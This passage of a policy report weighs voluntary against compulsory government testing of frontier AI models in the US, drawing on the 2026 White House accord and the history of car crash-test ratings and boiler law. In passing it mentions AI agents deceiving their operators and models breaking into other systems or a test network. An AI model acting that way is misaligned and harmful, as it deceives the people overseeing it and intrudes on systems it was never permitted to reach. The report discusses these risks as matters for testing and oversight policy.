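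Not all developers want the government to enforce restraint. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligent systems, but Parekh notes that their essay gives the government no role in enforcing them. OpenAI's earlier legislative proposal, however, did include a compulsory evaluation. A law isn't close either. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

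### Empty or arbitrary

Critics of an early mandate argue that, without a sound test, it could go wrong in two ways. Lawmakers could choose an easy test that every model passes, which would make the law ineffective, and a certificate may make people feel safer than they are. Or lawmakers could leave the decision to officials' judgment, in which case a company could lose months of sales because of an opinion that nobody can check, and an administration could punish a company it disliked.

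Supporters can answer the charge that binding requirements would be empty by arguing that a test is useful even when nobody can fail it. S. 2938 relies on this argument. It sends the results to Congress, which learns from them what a sensible standard would be. The argument seems right if the government has the staff to run the tests and Congress reads the results.

The objection that a blocking power would be used arbitrarily is harder to answer. Lifland concedes that disputes over whether to block a model "seem intractable to avoid" while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and that a blocking power has "many huge problems". Lifland supports it anyway, because otherwise the companies would make the same uncertain judgments while having a commercial interest in the outcome. To reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions, Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process. In June he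 proposed limiting the blocking power to four named risks, with safeguards against political favoritism.

Supporters can also point out that the government already acts arbitrarily without a testing mandate. Its 2026 ban on Anthropic's newest models was not made under any testing agreement. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants legislation as soon as possible because officials otherwise fall back on legal powers not designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company". A statute could require officials to give notice and reasons, and could let the company appeal.

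These replies work well for a law that compels access and testing. They work less well for the enforceable standards that the September signatories put first, because the letter does not propose a particular standard. Procedural rules can require an official to explain a decision and hear an appeal, but the official still needs a way to tell whether a model that breaks into the test network in half its attempts is too dangerous to release.

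## The case for keeping government testing voluntary

People who want testing to stay voluntary argue that if nobody can say which test result makes a model too dangerous to release, officials shouldn't have the power to decide which models can be released. In their view, the government can examine models with the companies' consent, and the companies are responsible for what they release.

### The White House and its allies

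The view has powerful supporters. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes President Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson said that the companies "can self-police", and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its lead over China. A testing mandate is much less restrictive than a moratorium, so Johnson's worry about China applies to it only as far as testing delays releases.

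David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, makes the most combative case for voluntary testing. He says developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the alarm was "becoming a panic". He also asks why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, an argument Bolt (2026) welcomed in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. No law stops a company from slowing down, but Amodei wants legislation because some competitors won't do so voluntarily, and Sacks's argument doesn't solve that problem.

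Sacks also accuses the leading companies of wanting regulation because they would profit from it. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had gone further in September, suggesting that someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off that month's debate. The economic argument is stronger, and it doesn't require a conspiracy, since a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

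Republican Senator Thom Tillis told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and what consequences companies should face for breaking the rules, and that Congress could then "codify some of them". His position is closer to the stepping-stone argument than to Sacks's.

### What companies share willingly

Testers need the help of a company's engineers as well as its model, because the engineers know how they trained it, what odd behavior they noticed and which prompts bring out its full ability. A law can make them hand over the model and answer questions, but it can't easily make them helpful. If a bad result can block a release, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to vet each answer and supply only what the statute lists. If the result carries no penalty, an engineer can bring a worrying finding to the institute while there is still time to fix the problem.

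There is some evidence that developers will cooperate without being compelled. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with the institute though no law required them to, and developers have given it access to versions of their models with the safeguards off. But no American developer has faced compulsory federal testing, so nobody can compare what companies give willingly with what they would give under a legal duty.

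Aviation suggests that a country can have both compulsory and voluntary programs. American aircraft makers must get their designs certified, while pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes in confidence to a voluntary program run by NASA. People file these reports because aviation authorities generally don't use them to punish anyone. An AI law could also require testing while keeping a voluntary channel separate from enforcement. The argument from access therefore supports having a voluntary channel more strongly than it supports relying on one alone.

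### Thresholds, licenses and open models

Rules written into law go out of date. The capacity-first camp therefore wants to wait until testing methods settle, but the voluntary camp doubts that they ever will. Computing thresholds are a good example of rules going out of date. On November 30, 2026, Sacks attacked a proposed cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and put the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. By his figure, the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in S. 2938 is a tenth of what the leading models use, and it will cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. An institute that tests by agreement can ask for a model because it looks worrying, whether or not it crosses a threshold.

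Sacks's main complaint about the lower cutoff was cost. Much of the work of getting a license is the same whatever the size of the model, so the smallest developers would have to spend the most relative to their training budgets. Suppose compliance costs $5 million per model and training costs rise in proportion to computing. Compliance would then add half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million model trained with 10<sup>25</sup>. These dollar amounts are hypothetical, but any fixed compliance cost would produce the same hundredfold gap.

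Lawmakers can close most of that gap by exempting smaller developers, as Anthropic proposed in June. The capture argument is therefore strong against a rule based only on a low computing threshold, but much weaker if the rule also depends on company size.

Exemptions don't settle the problem of open-weight models, because large companies publish those too. A developer can repair a closed model, monitor how customers use it and withdraw it, but can do none of this once people have downloaded an open one. A user with modest resources can also train away an open model's safeguards. An agency that licensed models on condition that they stayed within some limit would have to refuse open ones or hold the original developer responsible for every altered copy.

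Some researchers objected to licensing well before the present debate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2023 essay, *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*, that the cost of training capable models would keep falling until no agency could police everyone able to do it. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry in a few companies, and preferred to strengthen society's defenses against misuse. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai and a developer of open models, argued the same year that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, so a safety license for building one would amount to a decision about who may have it.

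Parekh notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has disagreed with Amodei about open-source AI all year. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so Huang has a commercial interest in open models, as Amodei does in closed ones. An American license also would not bind the Chinese laboratories that publish many of the best open models, so a strict regime could leave American users with mostly Chinese open models.

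Nobody can recall an open model after its release, which is also the best reason to test it thoroughly beforehand. A law that required testing but not approval would leave the developer free to publish. These critics have a serious case against requiring approval, the last step in the table of mandates, but they give little reason to object to compulsory access or testing.

### Auditors and courts

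Someone still has to check the companies' work, and supporters of voluntary testing would prefer private assessors. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). He seems to mean outside assessors, but it's unclear from the phrase who would appoint them or whether a company could refuse them. Cruz also wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and in September he was working on an AI bill with John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He belongs only partly in the voluntary camp, since he prefers private judgment to a federal testing authority but doesn't oppose federal law.

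The disagreement over auditors is narrow, because Cantwell's October framework also involves outsiders. NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and third parties would test continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested that tests for weapons design might need national security expertise, while third parties might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell and Cruz could probably agree on much of the auditors' work, but she would make it a legal requirement, with penalties still to be negotiated.

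Private auditors can pay market salaries and hire faster than a federal office. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and the auditor has an incentive to be lenient because the company decides whether to renew its contract.

Liability is supposed to give companies a reason to test their models well, since they would have to pay for the damage those models do, without an official having to choose the test. This works for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and smaller than the company's assets. It works badly for the disasters that worry people most, because the damages could exceed what any company could pay, and investigators might never establish which model was involved. American injury law is also mostly state law, so Congress could remove the lawsuits this argument depends on if it overrode state law too broadly.

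### The accord of September 29

The main working example of the voluntary approach is the joint commitment of September 29, 2026, titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the institute, did not sign, and neither did Amazon. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

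1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from everyone above and makes sure the fixes happen.

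The accord's structure is much like that of financial oversight at listed companies, which have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The law requires listed companies to have the outside audit and the independent committee, but the accord is voluntary.

None of the four layers involves government testing, which continues separately under the institute's agreements and the June executive order. The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If the accord succeeds, its success will mostly be evidence for self-policing. It won't show that the government learns enough from the models companies choose to share.

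The signatories and the administration disagree on whether the accord is the final step. Its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord had no dates at first. On December 3 the six companies agreed on some dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force had issued a directive on incident reporting in October. The first two columns of the table below follow the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The third column lists the evidence an outsider would want.

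| Date | What each company will do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head and whom that person reports to |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of access |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, or an auditor's description of them |
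| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | A statement that it met, and what it told managers to fix |

The companies "committed" to having minimum standards but will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include breaking a public promise, but a promise to "aim" at something would be hard to enforce.

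### How to tell whether the accord works

Outsiders can check part of the answer against the accord's dates. By early January 2027, they should be able to read six roadmaps and ask six companies who their auditors are. By early February, they can ask about the standards and the board meetings. If a company misses a date and neither the task force nor the other signatories act, the accord will have failed on its own terms within five months of the signing.

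Meeting the dates would be an improvement on the last attempt. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Fortune (2023) reported that some of these called for third-party oversight but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The December schedule addresses the auditing, at least on paper, because each company now has to hire an auditor by a fixed date, but nobody is responsible yet for enforcing the schedule.

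Stan notes that the auditors, once hired, have no deadline for finishing. If an auditor hired at the end of December needs six months, the first findings will arrive in the middle of 2027, after the company has probably released several more models. It would be convincing evidence of success if an auditor got to see models in internal use, found a serious fault and reported it, and the company then delayed a release to fix it. A year of clean reports would be weaker evidence, because the models might be safe or the companies might have shown the auditors very little.

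The first layer is meant to stop models from entering other people's systems. How serious the incidents are, and whether the company found them before the victim did, would be more useful measures than the number of incidents, because better monitoring will turn up break-ins that companies used to miss. A rising count in early 2027 could therefore be a good sign.

Congress may not wait for any of this. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were already debating in November how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. That Congress opens in January, within weeks of the companies' first deadlines. Companies that meet the deadlines could tell legislators that self-policing is working months before any auditor has to report on whether it is.

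## Did crash-test ratings lead to vehicle safety mandates?

Carmakers had already been subject to binding federal safety standards for more than ten years when the US government published its first crash-test ratings. The ratings come from the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which the federal road-safety regulator has run since the late 1970s. People who expect voluntary AI testing to become law often cite cars as a precedent, in the mistaken belief that compulsory safety rules followed once carmakers began competing for good scores.

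### Standards first, ratings later

In September 1966, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. *Public Law 89-563* (1966) assigned the job to the secretary of commerce, whose department now houses the AI institute. The secretary had until January 31, 1967, to issue a first set of standards based on existing ones, and another year to issue new and revised standards. The first set appeared in the *Federal Register* (1967) on February 3 and applied to cars built from the start of 1968.

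The law owed more to a scandal involving General Motors than to any test. The Federal Highway Administration's official history recounts how Senator Abraham Ribicoff called Ralph Nader to testify in February 1966. Nader had just published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked carmakers for selling dangerous designs. He told the senators that a civilized society should want to protect even "the nut behind the wheel" from dying for a moment's carelessness. Within weeks the public learned that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him, and the company's president had to apologize to the Senate.

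The legal basis for ratings came six years later, when a 1972 consumer information law let the regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tell buyers how well different cars protect people in a crash. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) dates the program (NCAP) to 1978. The agency announced its first results at an outdoor press conference in Washington in spring 1979, according to an official involved, whose recollection was published by the Australian road-safety program NRSPP. Japanese carmakers, whose cars had done badly, came with prepared statements about the improvements they were making.

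NCAP took its frontal crash test from the existing federal standard, under which a car carrying instrumented dummies hits a barrier at 30 miles per hour. NCAP ran the test at 35 miles per hour, and because crash energy rises with the square of the speed, the car has to absorb 36 percent more. The federal standard also limits the forces on a dummy's head, chest and thighs. NCAP has no such limits, and a car that does badly in its test can stay on sale.

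NCAP is therefore evidence that published tests can push companies to exceed an existing legal minimum, but it can't show that voluntary testing leads to such a minimum.

### Where the first standards came from

The regulators of 1966 could build on earlier work, some of it from government purchasing. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying a passenger vehicle for their own use unless it had the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing office. Carmakers could still sell cars without those devices to everyone else. The law gave officials two years of practice in writing vehicle safety requirements before they had to write them for the whole market.

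The rest came mostly from the industry's professional society of engineers, which had published voluntary standards for parts such as brakes and lights. In *FMVSS Interpretation* (Carter, 1972), an NHTSA official told a law firm that the first federal standards had to be based on existing safety standards as far as possible. The government had less than five months to do the work, so it could hardly have started from nothing.

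This is better evidence for the stepping-stone argument than NCAP is. A political opening came suddenly, lawmakers set a very short deadline, and officials turned existing voluntary material into law, which largely fits the last two steps of the argument. But the material consisted of written specifications, and Congress acted without waiting for a government laboratory to build up years of test results.

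In 1970 the federal accident investigators at the NTSB recommended that GSA "again" set advanced standards for government vehicles, higher than those the law now required of every car. They also wanted regulators to use GSA's experience with those vehicles when raising the general standards. The recommendation suggests that GSA's voluntary purchasing rules, which came before the mandate, stopped exceeding the legal standards once the mandate existed.

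### Whether the ratings matched real crashes

For its first fifteen years, NCAP published scores without good evidence that they predicted who would survive a real crash. Congress eventually asked for a study, and the statistician Charles Kahane did the most careful part of it.

It was hard to separate a car's effect on death rates from its driver's. Among cars of the late 1980s, the Chevrolet Corvette had almost nine times as many deaths per registered car as the safest Volvo, mostly because of who drove it and how they drove. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash on the same road, so it no longer matters much which driver was careless. Who survives depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, how much each car weighs,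 and the drivers' age and sex.

Kahane found 396 head-on collisions in the federal record of fatal accidents between two cars from model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one of them died, and NCAP had tested both models or close equivalents. He then calculated how many drivers in each group of cars would be expected to die based only on the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, and compared this with the number who had died.

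In 125 of the collisions, for example, one car had subjected its dummy's chest to more than 56 times the force of gravity in the NCAP test, and the other had stayed at or below that level. Kahane expected 68.2 driver deaths in the cars with the worse result and counted 80. In the cars with the better result, he expected 77.6 and counted 74. Relative to the expected deaths, drivers of the cars with the better result had a 19 percent lower risk of dying. A weighted score that combined head, chest and thigh results showed a larger difference, 26 percent across 117 collisions. Kahane's overall estimate of the difference was 15 to 25 percent.

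Scores and survival also improved together. The share of cars in Kahane's sample with a poor combined score fell from 49 percent in the first four model years to 9 percent in 1987–91. Over the same period, the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on collisions fell by 24 percent. Kahane did not credit NCAP with all of this, because a federal requirement for automatic protection, such as air bags or self-fastening belts, was changing cars at the same time. Carmakers also had to worry about lawsuits over dangerous designs.

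One of his less quoted findings matters more for anyone considering a mandate. The dividing line that best separated safer from less safe cars was close to the limits already in the federal standard, and cars with excellent scores did no better on the road than cars with average ones. Regulators had set roughly the right limits long before researchers could prove it, which became possible only after state laws got enough drivers to wear belts. Waiting for that proof would have delayed the standard for a long time.

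The GAO, Congress's auditor, was less impressed by the program. Its report *Highway Safety* questioned whether repeated NCAP tests gave consistent results and pointed out that a frontal test could predict protection only in frontal crashes, but it also found a statistically significant relationship between predicted injuries and death rates. Most cars did badly in 1979, but by the program's fortieth anniversary most were getting high marks. Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) credits the ratings with getting carmakers to compete on safety, but complains that this "starflation" means buyers can no longer tell vehicles apart.

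### Stability control

For some newer technologies, testing or a voluntary program came before a mandate. The quickest case was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skidding car from spinning or rolling over. Carmakers had offered it for years, and crash studies in the early 2000s found that it greatly reduced single-vehicle crashes. In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to write a rollover-prevention rule that drew on stability technology. The agency issued the rule in 2007, and it covered every new light vehicle by model year 2012.

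The case of stability control is fairly encouraging for people who want evidence before a mandate. The evidence was strong, the system worked on cars already on the road, and only six or seven years passed between the statute and full coverage. Even so, publicity alone had not put the system in every vehicle, and lawmakers had to order the rule. NHTSA later observed that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control while it was part of NCAP, and that the figure for rear-visibility technology was similar.

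### Automatic emergency braking: the pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to detect an imminent crash, then brakes if the driver doesn't, or brakes harder if the driver presses the pedal too gently. NHTSA added the related warning systems to NCAP in 2011. In November 2015, it decided to add automatic braking itself, starting with model year 2018.

Two months later, the consumer groups Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned the agency to require the technology on all light vehicles. They argued that it was mature, that the agency had researched it thoroughly, and that nobody could enforce either a rating or a promise.

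In March 2016, while the petition was pending, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, announced that twenty carmakers had pledged to make automatic braking standard on nearly all their vehicles. The carmakers, which together held more than 99 percent of the US market, would do this from September 2022 for lighter vehicles and from September 2025 for heavier ones. The petitioners objected that the pledge left out one of the three technologies they had asked for and that its performance requirements were weaker than NCAP's.

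Consumer advocates eventually sued NHTSA for not answering their petition on automatic emergency braking. Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* quotes Joan Claybrook, who led NHTSA when NCAP published its first results: "Voluntary standards don't work." Her remark carries some weight because she had more reason than most to believe in publicity.

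The agency turned the petition down in January 2017, two days before the Obama administration left office. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) sets out its reasons:

- NCAP and the pledge together would produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule.
- Carmakers were already adding the technology, so the agency saw no market failure to correct.
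- A rule would take as many as three years longer than the pledge, and possibly more, to make braking systems standard. IIHS estimated that having them three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.
- Fixed requirements could hold back a technology that was still changing quickly.
- The agency had more urgent rules to write, and could always start on this one later.

The argument about speed was serious, because if it was right, insisting on a mandate would have meant avoidable injuries. But the document also shows that regulators refused a specific request for a mandate and gave the voluntary program as a main reason. Arguments about voluntary schemes usually leave open whether the scheme displaced a mandate, and here there is direct evidence that it did.

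### Automatic emergency braking: the rule

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024.

By then the agency had changed its mind about how much the voluntary measures could do. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives the pledge credit for getting some form of automatic braking into about 90 percent of new light vehicles by 2022. But the pledge tested systems at no more than 25 miles per hour, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in faster crashes. The three sets of requirements differ enormously:

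| Measure | What the braking system has to do | How many vehicles it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| NCAP rating | Pass the program's tests for braking behind another vehicle | About 65 percent of model year 2022 vehicles |
| 2016 pledge | Slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | About 90 percent of new light vehicles in 2022 had a system |
| 2024 rule | Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and detect and brake for pedestrians by day and in the dark | All new light vehicles, from 2029 or later |

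A car that slows from 25 miles per hour to 15 before hitting the vehicle in front satisfies the pledge, but the rule requires it to avoid contact.

The other large difference concerns pedestrians. Buyers who compare ratings are usually thinking about the people inside the car, so publicity gives carmakers less reason to protect people outside it. NHTSA made this point when it doubted whether earlier experience with NCAP could predict how fast pedestrian braking would spread. Publicity would likewise give AI developers less reason to reduce risks that fall on people other than their customers, which include most of the dangers the institute tests for.

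Still, the years of voluntary testing do seem to have led to a better mandate in this case. NHTSA based the 2024 rule's tests on NCAP's procedures and raised the speeds. It also had years of results, including tests in which many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its existing procedures. A rule written in 2017 would probably have been much weaker, because the petitioners had asked only for the tests that NCAP used or planned and for those from the agency's own research. NHTSA expected the 2024 rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

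Those benefits may arrive late. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued over the rule in January 2025, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The group's announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), includes a background section on the voluntary commitment. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

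On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cites preliminary NCAP tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, and it may well be right about the cars' limits. The NCAP ratings program was first a reason not to write a rule and then the source of the rule's tests, and its results are now a reason to postpone the rule. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the move "an unnecessary delay" and found it odd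 that the same department was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

Eight days after the proposal, the insurers' institute announced that all 20 carmakers had fully met their pledge. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) notes that many current systems perform far better than the pledge required, and partly credits the institute's own tougher ratings. Although the carmakers met the pledge's low standard on schedule, there is no settled date for the higher standard.

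### A rating without a mandate

Some tests change products without becoming law. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The test imitates clipping a tree or pole, which the car's main crash structure can miss. Many well-regarded cars did badly at first. Carmakers redesigned them within a few years, though no federal standard includes such a test.

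Some companies, however, redesigned only the side the test hit. In 2016, IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The institute then began rating the passenger side too, and carmakers started to strengthen it. As an independent tester, IIHS could fix the gap within about a year, far faster than NHTSA could have amended a rule, but only because it had checked whether the untested side was weaker.

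Evidence on the insurers' earlier frontal ratings suggests that such tests reflect real-world safety, though imprecisely. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend toward lower driver death rates in better-rated vehicles, although the trend varied by vehicle type and was not always statistically significant.

### Order, delay and cause

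These cases follow no standard sequence. The basic safety standards came before the ratings. Stability control and automatic braking were voluntary before they became mandatory, and the small-overlap test is still not required by law after 14 years. Each of the three camps can therefore find a precedent for AI in the history of car safety.

The delay from starting with a voluntary scheme is easiest to estimate for automatic braking. In 2017 NHTSA thought a rule would take up to three years longer than the pledge, or somewhat more, which suggests that systems would have become compulsory around 2025 or a little later. The actual deadline is 2029 and will probably become 2031. By the agency's estimate, refusing the petition therefore delayed a binding requirement by roughly four to six years. The delayed rule is much stricter than the one the petitioners would have got, and most buyers had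 a basic system in the meantime. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many more lives an early, weaker rule would have saved than the pledge did, and nobody seems to have worked that out.

The cause of the mandates is less clear. Congress ordered both the stability-control and the braking rules, the latter after NHTSA had declined to act. Good tests made it easier for lawmakers to ask for a rule, since they could point to a technology that worked. But NHTSA had similar evidence in 2017 and used it to argue against one. Officials could write a mandate because they could test the technology, but whether they did depended on who was in charge and what else they wanted to do.

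### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that NHTSA does not need a carmaker's consent to test a car. It buys its NCAP cars from dealers, as any customer can, so a carmaker cannot keep a bad model out of the program. Only the carmaker's response to the rating is voluntary. The institute's evaluations of open-weight models are fairly similar to NCAP, but its tests of unreleased American models depend on the developer's consent. The success of crash ratings therefore provides little evidence about whether testing by agreement will work.

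Under NCAP, carmakers improved their cars because buyers, insurers and journalists saw the scores. A testing office loses most of that pressure if it keeps its results confidential, or if the White House stops it from publishing its assessments, as happened to the institute in June 2026. The office may still persuade a developer to fix a fault privately, but the history of car safety provides no evidence about private persuasion.

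Validation will also be harder for AI. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, yet Kahane found only 396 collisions that suited his method. Evaluators will never have that many AI catastrophes to compare with test scores. They can check some results against smaller harms, such as successful break-ins, but limits meant to prevent rare catastrophes will have to rest on judgment for a long time. Kahane's finding about the federal limits suggests that regulators can choose a sensible limit before they can prove it. But auto safety regulators had physics and injury research to guide them, and a crash test that changed little from one decade to the next.

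The car regulator has already had similar trouble with software. According to the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA still plans to ask the public how to assess self-driving systems, and expects eventually to find tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA has written vehicle standards for almost sixty years, but it does not yet have such tests for an AI driver, whose job is far narrower than a general-purpose model's. It has reason to word such tests carefully, because a federal court in 1972 faulted one of its rules for describing the crash-test dummy too loosely.

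The two agencies also differ in legal authority. Since 1966, NHTSA has been able to write binding safety rules without a new act of Congress, and when it refused the braking petition, it said it could begin a rule later if the pledge fell short. Even so, it took a new act to make NHTSA begin one. The institute has no power to write binding rules, so if its agreements with developers fall short, it can only report the problem and wait for someone else to legislate.

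## What testing bodies contributed when disasters brought legislation

Lawmakers often ignore a danger for years and then pass a law within months of a disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this a common observation among scholars of regulation. The stepping-stone argument depends on what testers can offer in those few months and whether the law's drafters use it. Testers of steam boilers, coal mines and medicines in the United States were all working well before the laws passed.

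### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed the best-known theory of such moments in 1984. He divided policymaking into three mostly independent streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should fix. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood, lobbying and who holds which office. A major change becomes possible when people are worried about a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have a reason and a chance to adopt it. Kingdon called this meeting of the three streams a policy window.

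Policy windows close quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so specialists may need to have one ready. They add that most windows close unused. This is the theoretical case for building testing capacity early. Testers can show that a problem exists, and their methods can become part of a solution, but they have little influence over politics.

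The theory is perhaps too easy to apply. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) regards its flexibility as a weakness, because its concepts fit most situations and most scholars use them superficially. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. A more demanding check is to ask what testers knew when the policy window opened, and how much of that knowledge the law's drafters used.

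### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions on steamboats led to the first federal safety regulation. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbor, killing 13 people, and the House considered a ban on high-pressure boilers. The bill died, partly because Congress knew almost nothing about why boilers exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed dozens of people in February 1830, the House asked the treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate.

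Ingham first sent two investigators to seek the industry's help, but steamboat owners and officers refused, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a customs official who tried repeatedly to inspect one boat in New York and found its captain always absent or indisposed. Ingham then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. The planned experiments would cost about $1,500, and historians generally consider the payment the first federal grant for scientific research.

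The researchers built a small boiler that let them watch the water inside, and blew up other boilers in a quarry outside the city. They disproved several popular theories:

- Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. It did not.
- Steamboat crews thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. A slow rise was just as dangerous.
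- Some engineers feared that water injected into very hot steam would turn into more steam and burst the boiler. In the experiments the pressure fell.

In 1836 the Franklin Institute recommended a system of inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

Congress did nothing with the recommendations for nearly two years. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838 at President Van Buren's urging, but the House did not act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April, killing more than 100 people. The bill became law in July. By Kingdon's account, this should have been an ideal window because the solution was ready before the disaster.

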